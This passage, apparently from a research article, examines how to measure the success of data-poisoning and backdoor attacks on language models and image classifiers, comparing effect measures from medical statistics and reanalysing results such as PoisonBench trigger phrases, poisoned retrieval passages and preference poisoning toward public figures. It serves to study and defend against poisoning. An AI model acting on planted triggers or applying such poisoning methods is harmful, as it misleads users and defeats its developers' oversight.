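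Their score, called Attack Success, is the share of the poisoned model's responses that mention the target word when the trigger is present, minus the same share for a clean model with an otherwise identical training setup. It is therefore a signed difference from baseline, in percentage points. These are the scores of four of the 22 models:

| Model | Tesla | Trump | Starbucks | Immigration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
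| Yi-1.5, 9 billion parameters | 0.41 | 1.77 | 0.56 | 0.07 |
| Llama 2, 7 billion | 4.26 | 95.91 | 94.94 | 72.38 |
| Llama 2, 13 billion | 11.06 | 2.05 | 25.22 | 9.53 |
| Qwen-1.5, 14 billion | 64.83 | 82.93 | 97.52 | 82.31 |

The differences between target words are as striking as those between models. The smaller Llama model mentioned Trump or Starbucks almost every time after the trigger but rarely mentioned Tesla. Fu and colleagues subtracted the baseline, so the clean model's tendency to mention some of these words more than others can't be the direct cause of the differences between words.

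The score also puts an upper limit on the baseline, because a difference can't exceed 1 - p0. Qwen's score of 97.52 for Starbucks means the clean model mentioned Starbucks in at most 2.48% of its responses. Its score of 82.31 for immigration allows a baseline of up to 17.69%. Depending on that baseline, the Abbott-corrected rate for immigration could be anywhere from 82% to 100%. The score alone therefore doesn't show whether the attack was less effective for immigration or merely had less room to raise the rate.

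Fu and colleagues also use the clean model's rate in a stealth score, which is 100% minus the absolute difference between that rate and the poisoned model's rate without the trigger. The larger Llama model scores 83.76% for Starbucks, so the two rates differ by about 16 points. The poisoned model's rate was almost certainly the higher one, since a clean assistant would hardly mention Starbucks in 16% of its responses. If so, about 16 of the 25 points in the poisoned model's Attack Success appeared without the trigger, and the trigger added only about 9.

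Using one clean rate for both scores assumes that the trigger doesn't affect a clean model. That is reasonable here, because the trigger, "What do you think?", has nothing to do with coffee shops.

*PoisonBench* also uses the name Attack Success for a different quantity. In another attack, Fu and colleagues swapped the better and worse responses in 5% of the training pairs to make the model less helpful, truthful, honest or obedient to instructions when the trigger appeared. The score for this attack is the clean model's average reward minus the poisoned model's, with rewards assigned by a separate model that rates quality. An average reward isn't a share of cases, so it has no odds or Abbott-corrected rate, and a score of 10 for this attack is not comparable with a score of 10 for mentioning Starbucks.

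### Total harm and near-zero baselines

The raw rate, without any of these adjustments, is the correct measure of total exposure, because bad outputs harm the people who use a poisoned system whatever their cause. If 80 responses in 100 contain a false answer, all 80 count toward that exposure, including the 19 that would have contained it anyway. But the raw rate does not measure the attack's contribution, so it can't show how much removing the poison would help.

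Reporting only the adjusted measures can mislead too. Dahal and Xiong tested a version of TrustRAG, a defence that filters out suspicious passages and tries to resolve contradictions between the rest and what the model already knows. On HotpotQA with one poisoned passage, the attacker's answer appeared in the following numbers of responses:

| | Original database | Poisoned database | Difference from baseline |
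|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 17 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 43 points |
| TrustRAG | 29 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 31 points |

With the defence, the poisoned system produced the attacker's answer just as often as before, but the baseline was higher. That rise alone cut the difference between the two rates by 12 points and lowered the rate ratio, odds ratio and Abbott-corrected rate. Dahal and Xiong therefore report the change in each rate along with the change in the difference. These counts come from string matching, which includes responses that reject the attacker's answer, so they may understate how well the defence works. A higher baseline would make the four measures misleading in the same way under any scoring rule.

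Another objection is that most baselines are close to zero, so adjusting for them makes no practical difference. Where the baseline really is that low, this is largely correct. The raw rate exceeds the difference from baseline by exactly p0. If the attack raises the rate at all, it exceeds the Abbott-corrected rate by

p0(1 - p1)/(1 - p0),

which is always less than p0 when the baseline is above zero. With a baseline of 2% or less, all three measures are therefore within 2 points of one another. If two tasks both have baselines that low and their raw rates differ by more than 2 points, neither adjustment can reverse their order.

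The rate ratio and odds ratio divide by p0, so a small change in a low baseline affects them far more than it affects the difference or the Abbott-corrected rate. If an attack succeeds 60% of the time, lowering the baseline from 1% to 0.1% raises the difference from 59 to 59.9 points and leaves the Abbott-corrected rate at about 60%, but it raises the rate ratio from 60 to 600 and the odds ratio from about 150 to about 1,500. A difference in ratios between two such tasks would mostly reflect how rare the behaviour was before the attack, which is also the hardest part to measure precisely.

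Many tasks have baselines well above zero. On the restyled hate speech posts that Shen and colleagues tested, clean models gave the attacker's label in 88% to 91% of cases. Even a small baseline matters if the attack is weak. With a success rate of 3% and a baseline of 2%, two thirds of the apparent successes would have occurred without the poison. Two of the 22 models in *PoisonBench* have scores below 1 point for both Tesla and Starbucks. If clean versions of those models mentioned the company in 1% of their responses, the baseline would account for more of the raw rate than the poison did.

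## What an adjusted rate assumes about how poisoning works

Researchers can also use each measure to predict an attack's success rate on a new task, and the predictions can differ greatly. Suppose poisoning raises the rate of the target behaviour on task A from 5% to 50%, while on task B the clean model already shows the behaviour 40% of the time. To predict the attack success rate on B, a researcher has to assume that some measure of the effect is the same on both tasks.

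| Measure assumed constant | Value on task A | Predicted rate on task B |
|---|---|---|
| Abbott-corrected rate | 47% | 68% |
| Difference from baseline | 45 points | 85% |
| Odds ratio | 19 | 93% |
| Rate ratio | 10 | 400% (impossible) |

If the rate on B were 80%, the attack would look weaker on B than on A by the difference and the odds ratio, but stronger by the Abbott-corrected rate. Any claim that an attack is equally effective on two tasks therefore assumes something about how the poison works.

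Medical researchers face the same problem when they apply a trial's result to patients with a different baseline risk. *The choice of effect measure for binary outcomes* (Huitfeldt, Goldstein and Swanson, 2018) uses the example of a hypothetical drug that raises the risk of a side effect from 2% to 3%. For patients whose risk is 10% without the drug, the predicted risk with it is 15% if the rate ratio is constant, 14.4% if the odds ratio is constant, 11% if the difference is constant, and 10.9% if the Abbott-corrected rate is constant.

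Most of the debate over these measures comes from medicine and psychology. Applying it to poisoned models is an inference, because none of the poisoning studies described so far tests which measure stays constant across tasks.

### Poison as an added cause

The Abbott-corrected rate is constant if poison acts as one more cause of the behaviour, alongside whatever makes the clean model show it. Finney's derivation for insecticides then carries over, with w as the probability that the poison would produce the behaviour on a test case by itself. If the poison never prevents the behaviour and acts independently of the natural causes,

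p1 = p0 + (1 - p0)w,

and solving for w gives the Abbott-corrected rate. On task A, w is 0.45/0.95, or 47%. On task B, the clean model shows the behaviour in 40 cases out of 100, and the poison adds it to 47% of the other 60, which makes 68.

*Risk Ratio, odds ratio, risk difference* (Colnet, Josse and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this account with Russian roulette. The game kills one player in six whatever their health, but some players would have died of other causes during the study. If nobody would have died otherwise, the game raises the death rate by 16.7 percentage points. If 60% would have died, it raises the rate by only 6.7 points, although it still kills one in six of those who would have lived.

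Independence is a doubtful assumption for language models, because poison may work best on the prompts that already bring out a behaviour. The table shows three possibilities that all produce the observed rise from 5% to 50% on task A.

| Where the poison acts | Share of prompts on which it acts | Predicted rate on task B |
|---|---|---|
| on all prompts that already show the behaviour, and some others | 50% | 50% |
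| independently of the natural causes | 47% | 68% |
| only on prompts that don't already show the behaviour | 45% | 85% |

The poison acts on about half the prompts in every row, but the predictions for B differ by up to 35 points. The last row matches a constant difference from baseline.

*Shall we count the living or the dead?* (Huitfeldt, Fox and colleagues, 2022) discusses a similar problem with drug allergies. People prone to allergic reactions in general are more likely to react whether or not they take the drug. The paper suggests comparing people with similar general susceptibility. For poisoning, this would mean comparing similar kinds of prompts across tasks.

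### When poison also removes the behaviour

The derivation also fails if poison prevents the behaviour on some prompts. Let k be the share of cases with the behaviour that keep it after poisoning, and w the share of the other cases that gain it. Huitfeldt and colleagues show that, in general,

p1 = p0 × k + (1 - p0) × w.

The added-cause account is the special case where k is 100%. Suppose instead that k is 70% and w is 60% on every task.

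| Baseline (p0) | Cases gained per 100 | Cases lost per 100 | Poisoned rate (p1) | Net change | Abbott-corrected rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 57 | 1.5 | 60.5% | +55.5 | 58% |
| 40% | 36 | 12 | 64% | +24 | 40% |
| 80% | 12 | 24 | 68% | -12 | -60% |

The poison does the same thing in every row, yet it seems to promote the behaviour on the first two tasks and suppress it on the third. At a baseline of 67%, the gains and losses would cancel out, and the attack would seem to have no effect.

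The rate ratio can also change with the baseline, even when the treatment works the same way. In an example from the 2018 paper, a treatment prevents 95% of the cases that would have occurred without it and causes the outcome in 1% of everyone else. It roughly doubles the risk in a population with a baseline of 0.5%, but cuts it by about three quarters in a population with a baseline of 5%.

Overall rates aren't enough to determine k and w separately. This is a serious obstacle in medicine, because nobody can observe the same patient both with and without the treatment. But a poisoning researcher can run the clean and poisoned models on the same prompts and count the gains and losses. In the HotpotQA experiment described earlier, for example, there were 46 gains and 3 losses, for a net rise of 43 responses.

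Some of these changes may be unrelated to the poison. If outputs are partly random, the researcher needs several samples per prompt. If the attack was on training data, a second clean model, trained separately, would show how many prompts change without poison.

Even paired results don't allow a direct test of independence, because when both the clean and the poisoned model show the behaviour on a prompt, nobody can tell whether the poison alone would have caused it.

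### Poison as a shift in log-odds

The odds ratio is constant under a different account, in which poison shifts the model's preference for the target by a fixed amount. A language model gives every possible next token a score. To get a token's probability, it raises the constant e (about 2.718) to the power of that token's score and divides by the sum of the same quantity over all tokens. If z is the target's score and R is the sum for all the other tokens, then

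p0 = e^z / (e^z + R),

and the odds of the target are e^z/R. Suppose poisoning adds d to the target's score and leaves the other scores alone. The odds become e^(z + d)/R, which is e^d times the old odds. Taking logarithms gives

ln[p1/(1 - p1)] = ln[p0/(1 - p0)] + d.

The odds ratio is therefore e^d whatever the baseline. On task A it is 19, so d is about 2.94. On task B, the same shift raises the odds from 0.67 to 12.7, which corresponds to a rate of 93%.

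This account fits the way language models compute probabilities, but the equation applies directly only when a single token, such as a label, decides the outcome. Whether a poem mentions a brand depends on many tokens. Training on poison also may not add the same d on every prompt.

Even if poisoning shifts the log-odds by the same amount on every prompt, average rates can hide this. Suppose task B consists of two equally large groups of prompts, with unpoisoned rates of 1% and 79%, so the average is 40%. A log-odds shift of 2.94 raises the first group to 16% and the second to 99%. The overall rate becomes 57%, compared with 93% if every prompt had started at 40%. The odds ratio computed from the averages is only 2, although poisoning multiplied the odds by 19 on every prompt.

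Colnet and colleagues give an example in which a treatment raises the rate of an outcome from 20% to 60% among women and from 0.6% to 3.5% among men. The odds ratio is about 6 in each group but 3.9 for everyone together. This is possible because the odds ratio is non-collapsible, meaning that its value for a whole population need not be a weighted average of its values for the subgroups. A researcher who expects a constant shift in log-odds should therefore estimate it from the rates on individual prompts.

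### Poison that removes a safeguard

A constant rate ratio would make sense if poisoning disabled a safeguard that normally blocks the behaviour. Suppose a model would show the behaviour in a share q of cases without the safeguard, and the safeguard independently blocks a share r of those. Then p0 = q(1 - r). If poisoning removes the safeguard completely, p1 = q and the rate ratio is 1/(1 - r), whatever the value of q. For example, if the safeguard blocks half the cases, removing it would raise a baseline of 20% to 40% and a baseline of 40% to 80%.

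This account can't fit tasks A and B with the same safeguard, because it would predict an impossible rate of 400% for task B. A ratio of 10 means that the safeguard blocks 90% of cases, so the clean model's rate can't exceed 10%. Task B's baseline is 40%, which rules out a shared safeguard even without attack results.

Huitfeldt and colleagues find this kind of mechanism implausible for most drug side effects. For penicillin, it would require a gene that prevents all allergic reactions as long as the patient doesn't take penicillin. They suggest that natural selection would have spread such a useful gene to everyone, because human ancestors never took the drug. A gene that causes a reaction only to penicillin would have made no difference to them, so it could survive in part of the population.

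That argument doesn't carry over to language models, because developers train them to refuse harmful requests. An attack that disables refusals may work like removing a safeguard, and the rate ratio may suit it better than it suits drug side effects. But this would hold only if refusals block about the same share of cases on each task, which is far from certain.

### Counting the living or the dead

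In 1958 the biostatistician Mindel Sheps argued that the denominator of an effect measure should be the number of people the treatment could have affected. A harmful treatment can harm only people who would otherwise have been well, so she compared the shares who remained well with and without it. For a beneficial treatment, she compared the shares who had the bad outcome, because the treatment can help only people who would otherwise have had it. For an attack that adds a behaviour, her rule gives the ratio (1 - p1)/(1 - p0), which is one minus the Abbott-corrected rate.

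Huitfeldt and colleagues (2022) defend this rule with the added-cause account and show how much it can change a prediction. A study in Israel found that a Covid-19 vaccine multiplied the risk of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart, by 3.2. For a patient with an unusually high baseline risk of 1%, a constant rate ratio predicts a risk of 3.2% after vaccination. Sheps's measure predicts about 1.003%, because the vaccine caused the condition in only about 27 people per million.

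Counting the opposite outcome can also reverse a comparison of ratios. *Disagreement Concerning Effect-Measure Modification* (Shannin and Brumback, 2021) gives an example in which an exposure raises a risk from 70% to 90% for men and from 20% to 30% for women. The risk becomes 1.29 times as high for men and 1.5 times as high for women, so the effect looks stronger for women. But the share who avoid the outcome falls from 30% to 10% for men, a factor of 3, and from 80% to 70% for women, a factor of 1.14, so by this measure the effect looks stronger for men.

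The earlier comparison of HotpotQA and Natural Questions shows the same reversal. With one poisoned passage, the rate ratio is larger on Natural Questions, but responses without the attacker's answer fell by a factor of 4.1 on HotpotQA (from 81 to 20) and only 3.4 on Natural Questions (from 95 to 28).

Shannin and Brumback prove that such reversals occur in one sixth of comparisons if all four risks are drawn at random between 0 and 100%. Real baselines and attack success rates don't follow that distribution, so the frequency among poisoning experiments could be quite different. They also show that the ordering given by the difference doesn't depend on which outcome a researcher counts, and neither does the ordering given by the odds ratio. If the two ratios agree on which effect is larger, the difference and the odds ratio give that ordering too. Shannin and Brumback recommend calculating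 both ratios and discussing any disagreement, whereas Sheps's rule picks one.

The odds ratio is appealing partly because it is symmetric, and Doi and colleagues claimed in 2020 that it doesn't depend on baseline risk. Huitfeldt and colleagues replied with an impossibility result. Suppose two groups have different baselines but the same mix of people who would and wouldn't respond to a treatment, and that this makes their odds ratios equal. The combined group has the same mix, so it should have the same odds ratio. But combining groups changes the odds ratio, as the example with men and women shows, unless the treatment has no effect or the groups have identical risks.

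Given this result, two tasks with the same share of susceptible prompts won't necessarily have equal odds ratios. Poisoning could still shift the log-odds by a constant amount on individual prompts, since that constancy would come from how the model turns scores into probabilities.

Colnet and colleagues favour the difference from baseline in most situations. They prove that, among collapsible measures, essentially only the difference can separate the effect from the baseline both within subgroups and in the whole population. Suppose an attack adds 20 points on factual questions and 50 on opinion questions, whatever the baselines. The overall rate will rise by 29 points on a test with 70% factual questions and by 41 on a test with 30%. Calculating an overall Abbott-corrected rate would also require the baseline for each kind of question.

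The argument depends on the number of added points being unrelated to the baseline. This can hold only within limits, since an attack can't add 45 points on a task with a baseline above 55%. In Russian roulette the added points shrink as the baseline rises, and there Colnet and colleagues accept Sheps's measure for subgroups. They and the defenders of Sheps agree on the mathematics and on that example, but disagree about which situation is normal. Neither side's view of what is normal has been tested for poisoning.

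Evidence from medicine is also limited. The 2022 paper cites evidence that the ordinary rate ratio is fairly stable for treatments that reduce risk. It describes its own case for Sheps's measure as purely theoretical and calls for tests on treatments that increase risk.

### Causal power

Psychologists reached the Abbott formula by studying how people judge causes. Cheng (1997), in *From Covariation to Causation*, argued that people use observed frequencies to estimate a hidden "causal power". *Four Psychological Asymmetries in Causal Reasoning* (Cheng, Novick and colleagues, 2007) defines this as the probability that a cause, when present, influences an effect. Under assumptions like those of the added-cause account, the causal power of a cause that produces an effect equals the Abbott-corrected rate.

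Cheng illustrates the idea with an allergy test. A doctor scratched her back in many places and put a different food on each scratch, and hives appeared at every spot. But Cheng was allergic to the scratches themselves, so the hives would have appeared without any food. The difference from baseline was zero for every food, yet the test gave no evidence that the foods were harmless. At a baseline of 100%, the causal power formula gives 0/0, which is correctly undefined.

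The reverse happens when a researcher tests whether something prevents an effect. A trial in which nobody has a headache can't show whether a drug relieves headaches, and a task on which the clean model never shows a behaviour can't show whether poison would suppress it. The small Llama model complied with 97 of 99 harmful requests before an attack. Testing whether the attack increased compliance therefore has nearly the same problem as the allergy test, because only two requests could have shown an increase.

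Whether people reason this way is disputed. Two experiments in *When Is a Cause the “Same”?* indicate that people carry causal power from one context to another. *From Covariation to Causation* (Buehner, Cheng and Clifford, 2003) reanalysed a study that Lober and Shanks had used to question the theory's empirical validity, while *The Meaning and Computation of Causal Power* (Luhmann and Ahn, 2005) challenged the theory itself. How people reason affects how readers will interpret an attack success rate, but it isn't evidence of how a model learns from poison.

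### Comparisons that depend on the scale

All four measures become simple differences if a researcher first converts the rates to a suitable scale.

| Constant measure | Scale on which poison adds a fixed amount |
|---|---|
| Difference from baseline | p |
| Rate ratio | ln(p) |
| Odds ratio | ln[p/(1 - p)] |
| Abbott-corrected rate | -ln(1 - p) |

Changing the scale can change which task shows the larger effect. If an attack raises the success rate from 5% to 20% on one task and from 40% to 60% on another, the effect is larger on the second task in percentage points (20 against 15) but larger on the first in log-odds (1.56 against 0.81).

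Loftus (1978), in *On interpretation of interactions*, raised this problem in memory research. In his hypothetical experiment, people recall items after 5 or 20 seconds under two conditions, and the probability of a correct answer falls more in one condition than in the other. This does not necessarily mean that people forget faster in that condition, because the probability only reflects the quality of the stored information and need not rise in proportion to it. Loftus drew four possible curves relating the two. With two of the curves, quality also fell faster in that condition, but with the third it fell equally in both, and with the fourth it fell faster in the other condition.

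In statistics, an interaction occurs when the effect of one factor depends on another, as when poison has a larger effect on one task than on another. Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues (2011), in *On the interpretation of removable interactions*, call an interaction removable if a change of scale can make it disappear. Loftus showed that if a researcher knows only that the probability rises with the hidden quantity, the only interactions safe to interpret are crossovers, in which the order of the conditions changes. For example, task A might have a lower rate than task B before poisoning and a higher one afterwards.

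When two attacks both raise the rate, and the rate on one task starts lower and ends higher than on the other, the rise on that task is larger on every increasing scale. The syntactic attack on the LSTM classifier raised the rate from 4.82% to 98.49% on AG News and from 47.59% to 93.08% on SST-2. The rate on AG News started lower and ended higher, so poisoning had the larger effect there by all four measures.

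Neither the HotpotQA range (19% to 80%) nor the Natural Questions range (5% to 72%) contains the other, so which task ranks higher depends on the scale. The check also assumes that the same scale applies to both tasks. That may be wrong if one task requires a label and the other a long text, because the same change inside the model could affect their rates differently.

### Data that could tell the accounts apart

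A researcher could test the accounts by applying several doses of poison to tasks with known baselines. Suppose three doses raise the rate on task A from 5% to 20%, 50% and 90%. The table shows what each account predicts for task B, which has a baseline of 40%.

| Rate on task A | Task B, constant Abbott-corrected rate | Task B, constant difference | Task B, constant odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
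| 20% | 49% | 55% | 76% |
| 50% | 68% | 85% | 93% |
| 90% | 94% | 125% (impossible) | 99% |

The highest dose rules out a constant difference but barely separates the other two accounts, because both predict rates near 100%. The lower doses separate those two much better. A rate of 68% on task B at the middle dose could come from a constant Abbott-corrected rate, or from a shift in log-odds that happens to be smaller on B. Such a coincidence becomes less likely if the results at the other doses also match the Abbott predictions.

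Such a test needs many cases. With 100 independent cases for each rate, the standard error for comparing the rises on A and B at the middle dose would be about 8 points, so even the 17-point gap between 68% and 85% would be hard to detect reliably. With 1,000 cases, the standard error would be about 2.6 points.

The researcher could also compare prompts within one task, which keeps the dose and the training the same. Repeated samples from the clean model could be used to sort the prompts into groups with low and high natural rates. If the added-cause account is right, poisoning should reduce the share of outputs without the behaviour by the same proportion in each group. If the log-odds account is right, the log-odds of the behaviour should rise by the same amount on each prompt. The researcher should sort the prompts with one set of samples and measure p0 with another, because some prompts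 will be put in the high group by chance.

Prompts with different baselines may also differ in how easily poison affects them, so the wrong account of how poisoning works could fit the results. A researcher could change the baseline on the same prompts by adding ordinary examples of the behaviour to the training data of both the clean and the poisoned model. But those examples might make the poison easier or harder to learn.

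## When the baseline also affects how easily a behaviour is taught

Subtracting the unpoisoned baseline rate, p0, removes the cases that would have shown the target behaviour anyway. The baseline still affects the result if a model more readily learns behaviours it already tends to show. Suppose a clean model recommends brand X in 10% of its answers and brand Y in 1%, and the same dose of poison raises these rates to 60% and 5%. The increases are 50 and 4 percentage points, but much of the gap between them may exist because the clean model already recommended X more often.

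Some gap between the brands would appear even if poison shifted the log-odds of both equally. The rise from 10% to 60% multiplies the odds by 13.5, and the same factor would take Y from 1% to 12%. Since Y reached only 5%, the poison also shifted its log-odds less. None of the usual measures corrects for this, because each stays constant across baselines only if poison works in one particular way.

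### Thirty famous people

Draganov and colleagues looked for such a pattern by poisoning three sizes of the Gemma-3 model (4, 12 and 27 billion parameters) in favour of 30 public figures, one at a time. For each figure, they used the same dataset of 10,000 examples on all three models. To measure prior preference, they asked each model questions such as "Who do you find more admirable: X or Y?" A figure's win rate is the share of comparisons with the other 29 that the figure won.

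The outcome was the change in attack success rate on 50 different questions. Half were general, such as who the model's favourite person is, and half asked for the greatest explorer, the most influential scientist and so on. These are the results for eight of the 30 people, with the change in percentage points:

| Person | Win rate, 4B | Change, 4B | Win rate, 12B | Change, 12B | Win rate, 27B | Change, 27B |
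|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nelson Mandela | 93% | +40 | 97% | +50 | 93% | +48 |
| Marie Curie | 76% | +58 | 87% | +38 | 90% | +46 |
| Albert Einstein | 68% | +18 | 74% | +56 | 62% | +42 |
| Richard Feynman | 78% | 0 | 76% | 0 | 70% | +2 |
| George Orwell | 74% | 0 | 69% | 0 | 67% | 0 |
| Neil Armstrong | 37% | 0 | 39% | +20 | 40% | +54 |
| LeBron James | 24% | +2 | 9% | +2 | 14% | +20 |
| Al Capone | 3% | 0 | 5% | 0 | 4% | 0 |

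Draganov and colleagues describe a soft positive trend that becomes noisy in the largest model. Their figures for all 30 people give correlations of 0.53, 0.53 and 0.41, from the smallest model to the largest. With so few people, the approximate 95% intervals are wide (0.2 to 0.75 for the first two correlations and 0.1 to 0.7 for the third), so the weaker trend in the largest model could be due to chance.

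A few people account for most of the trend. In the smallest model, ten people had win rates above 65%. Five of them rose by 18 to 58 points, while the other five, including Feynman and Orwell, rose by 10 points at most. Nobody with a lower win rate rose by more than 6 points. A strong prior preference therefore seems necessary but not sufficient for a large rise in that model. It wasn't necessary in the largest model, where Armstrong had the largest rise with a win rate of 40%.

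The people differ in how well the 50 questions suit them, as well as in how much the models favour them. The question about explorers suits Armstrong, but few of the others suit a composer such as Beethoven, who rose by at most 2 points. The datasets may also differ in strength, because another model, GPT-4.1 Mini, wrote the examples and may have written more effective ones for people it favoured.

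Comparing the same person across the three models keeps the dataset and the questions fixed. Armstrong's win rate barely changed with model size, but his rise went from 0 to 54 points. Curie's win rate was highest in the largest model, but her rise was greatest in the smallest. Prior preference, at least as the win rate measures it, doesn't explain these differences. The rises are relative to the original models rather than to models fine-tuned on clean data, so they include any effect of ordinary fine-tuning.

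### Comparing a change with its own starting value

A simpler study that correlated each target's rise with its p0 would be misleading, because the rise is p1 - p0 and any chance error in p0 enters both quantities with opposite signs.

Suppose the true rate is 20% for each of 30 targets, and an attack has no effect. A researcher asks 50 questions per target before and after the attack, so each measured rate has a standard deviation of about 5.7 points. A target that happens to score 26% before the attack will score 20% afterwards on average, which looks like a fall of 6 points. One that happens to score 14% will seem to rise by 6. If the measured p0 and p1 vary independently across targets, with standard deviations s0 and s1, the correlation between p0 and the rise is

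-s0/√(s0² + s1²),

which is -0.71 when the two standard deviations are equal. An attack that raised every rate by the same amount would produce nearly the same correlation, and the researcher might conclude that it works best on behaviours the model rarely shows. More questions wouldn't help in this example, because they would shrink s0 and s1 together. They help only if the targets' true baselines differ. The rate ratio, the odds ratio and the Abbott-corrected rate have the same problem, since p0 appears in all of them.

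Measuring the preference separately avoids this problem. The answers about who is more admirable are not used to calculate the rise, so chance errors in them can weaken the correlation but cannot create a negative one. A researcher could also split the clean model's answers into two random halves, using one to rank the targets and the other to calculate the rise.

With either method, a high baseline still limits how far the attack success rate can rise, which could hide part of a positive relationship between preference and susceptibility.

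### What a baseline of zero can hide

Draganov and colleagues also attacked three models from other families or generations, using 20,000 examples per target. These are the shares of answers that named the target after poisoning:

| Model | Reagan | Catholicism |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4, 12 billion parameters | 6% | 38% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 74% | 40% |
| Qwen3, 14 billion | 96% | 12% |

The clean versions all scored 0%, so the difference from baseline and the Abbott-corrected rate both equal the raw rate. Susceptibility still differed despite the equal measured baselines. No model was consistently the most vulnerable, since Qwen had the highest rate for Reagan and the lowest for Catholicism.

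One possible explanation is that the true baselines differed. A score of 0 on 50 questions is compatible with a true rate of up to about 6%, and a behaviour with a probability of one in a thousand would usually get the same score as one with a probability of one in a billion. If poisoning multiplies the odds of the behaviour by a fixed amount, such differences can greatly affect the rate after poisoning.

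| Clean model's probability | Chance of 0 in 50 answers | Rate after odds × 1,000 | Rate after odds × 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 95% | 50% | 99.9% |
| 1 in a million | over 99.99% | 0.1% | 50% |
| 1 in a billion | almost 100% | 0.0001% | 0.1% |

So three tasks could have the same measured baseline and the same shift in log-odds, yet the attack would appear to succeed on only one of them.

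The clean model's log-probability of the target could distinguish these cases without billions of samples. The researcher gives the model the question followed by the target answer and reads the probability of each token in that answer. If "Ronald" has a probability of 0.002 and "Reagan" has a probability of 0.9 after "Ronald", the full name has a probability of 0.0018. The log-probability of the whole answer is the sum of the logarithms of its token probabilities, about -6.9 for an answer with a probability of one in a thousand and -20.7 for one in a billion.

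An answer can usually take several forms, so the researcher has to add up the probabilities of all the wordings the success criterion accepts. This is practical for a short answer but much harder for a word that could appear anywhere in a long text. Some commercial services also don't provide the probabilities of unlikely tokens.

### Predicting which images are easy to poison

Image classifiers provide a more direct test of whether a clean model's behaviour predicts susceptibility. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, studied attacks that make a classifier give one particular test image a chosen wrong label. The attacker uses no trigger and makes tiny changes to some training images, usually 1% of them. For the main attack, the researchers trained eight classifiers for each pair of test image and wrong label, and counted how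 many gave the image that label.

The first attacks targeted 100 pictures of planes from CIFAR-10, using each of the nine wrong labels. The average success rate was 79%, but 59% of the 900 combinations of picture and label succeeded every time and 17% succeeded less than 40% of the time.

To predict these differences, Xu and colleagues trained clean classifiers from 100 random starting points and recorded how often they labelled each image correctly over 40 passes through the training data. The attack succeeded 47.28% of the time on the 50 planes that the classifiers labelled correctly most often, compared with 93.83% on the 50 they labelled correctly least often.

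Subtracting p0 cannot remove that gap. Some of the less consistent images would have received the attacker's label without poisoning, but a clean classifier gives each image only one label, which can match at most one of the nine wrong labels. The average baseline is therefore at most 11.1%, and subtracting it leaves a rise of at least 82 points for the less consistent images and at most 47 for the others.

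Another experiment retrained only the final layer of pretrained networks. It used only images that every clean classifier labelled correctly at the end of training, so the measured baseline was zero for all of them. One attack succeeded on 49.8% of the images with consistently confident clean predictions and 94.7% of those with the least confident predictions. A weaker attack succeeded on 1.2% and 28.4% of the same groups.

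The clean classifiers also gave the attacker's label a higher average probability in the cases where the attack succeeded. Under the stronger attack, this probability averaged 4.3% for successes and 0.1% for failures. Under the weaker one, the averages were 14.2% and 1.2%. This fits the idea that cases with a measured baseline of zero can still differ in important ways, although unusual images might be easier to poison for other reasons.

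A further result suggests that the clean classifier's final probabilities are not always enough to predict how easily a behaviour is taught. An attack that tried to turn planes into birds succeeded 46.8% of the time on one group of images and 90.5% on another. The clean classifier's final confidence in "plane" averaged 99.85% in the first group and 99.99% in the second, so its probability for "bird" averaged at most 0.01% in the group that was easier to poison. That group differed from the first in its lower accuracy over the whole course of training (92% against almost 100%).

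Xu and colleagues also tried to predict which wrong label would be easiest to induce. For each label, they calculated how far they had to move a clean classifier's weights in a single step to make it give that label. They excluded combinations for which a clean classifier already gave the attacker's label. In eight of the ten image classes, the label with the highest success rate needed a smaller step than the one with the lowest.

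Comparing the most and least consistent images exaggerates how well consistency predicts attack success on ordinary images. In a random sample of 200 planes, the correlation between the two was only -0.14 for the main attack and -0.51 for another. On TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes, the pattern sometimes reversed. In one test, the attack succeeded 66% of the time on the most consistent images and 25% on the least consistent. Xu and colleagues think the classifiers had too few examples per class to produce stable predictions.

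The dose also affects how visible these differences are. With 1% poison, attacks on dog pictures succeeded 96% of the time on the more consistent images and 99% on the less consistent ones. With 0.25%, the rates were 59% and 95%. Two tasks can therefore appear equally vulnerable because the dose is high enough for attacks to succeed on both.

### Rare and common names in PoisonBench

Fu and colleagues suggest that an attack's success with a target word may be related to how often clean models use that word. They counted how many of each clean model's 8,552 responses mentioned each word. The table compares the average counts with the average attack scores, which already exclude the clean rate.

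| Target | Clean responses that mention it, per 8,552 | Average attack score |
|---|---|---|
| Trump | about 29 | 31 |
| Immigration | about 11 | 35 |
| Tesla | about 5 | 16 |
| Starbucks | about 1 | 34 |

The averages show no simple relationship between a word's baseline rate and its attack score. Starbucks was the rarest word in clean responses, yet it had a higher attack score than Tesla in 15 of the 22 models. Four words are too few to rule out a relationship, especially since they also differ in how naturally they fit into a conversation.

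The counts show that a lack of room for mentions to increase can't explain the different scores. For example, the 14-billion-parameter Qwen-1.5 model scored about 15 points lower for immigration than for Starbucks. But its clean version mentioned immigration in only 15 responses, or 0.2%, so mentions of immigration had almost as much room to increase as mentions of Starbucks.

Tesla's low average depended on the trigger and the stage of fine-tuning that was poisoned, not just on the word. With the usual trigger, "What do you think?", the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model scored 5.61 for Tesla, but it scored 93.62 with "energy saving mode" and 84.53 with "take a nap". When Fu and colleagues poisoned an earlier stage of fine-tuning instead, the same model's scores for the four words ranged from 89 to 99, compared with 6 to 86 in the original experiment.

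## How to design and report a comparison across tasks

A clean model that never shows the target behaviour in 50 independent trials could still have a true rate of up to 5.8%. At that rate, 50 trials without the behaviour would happen about 5% of the time, so 5.8% is the upper limit of a one-sided 95% interval. The limit falls to 3.0% after 100 trials without the behaviour and to 0.6% after 500. A researcher who wants to show that a baseline is below 1% needs 299 trials, all without the behaviour.

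### Sampling error after an adjustment

The difference from baseline contains the chance errors of both p1 and p0. If p1 comes from n1 cases and p0 from n0 separate cases, the standard error of the difference is

√(p1(1 - p1)/n1 + p0(1 - p0)/n0),

and a 95% interval extends about 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate.

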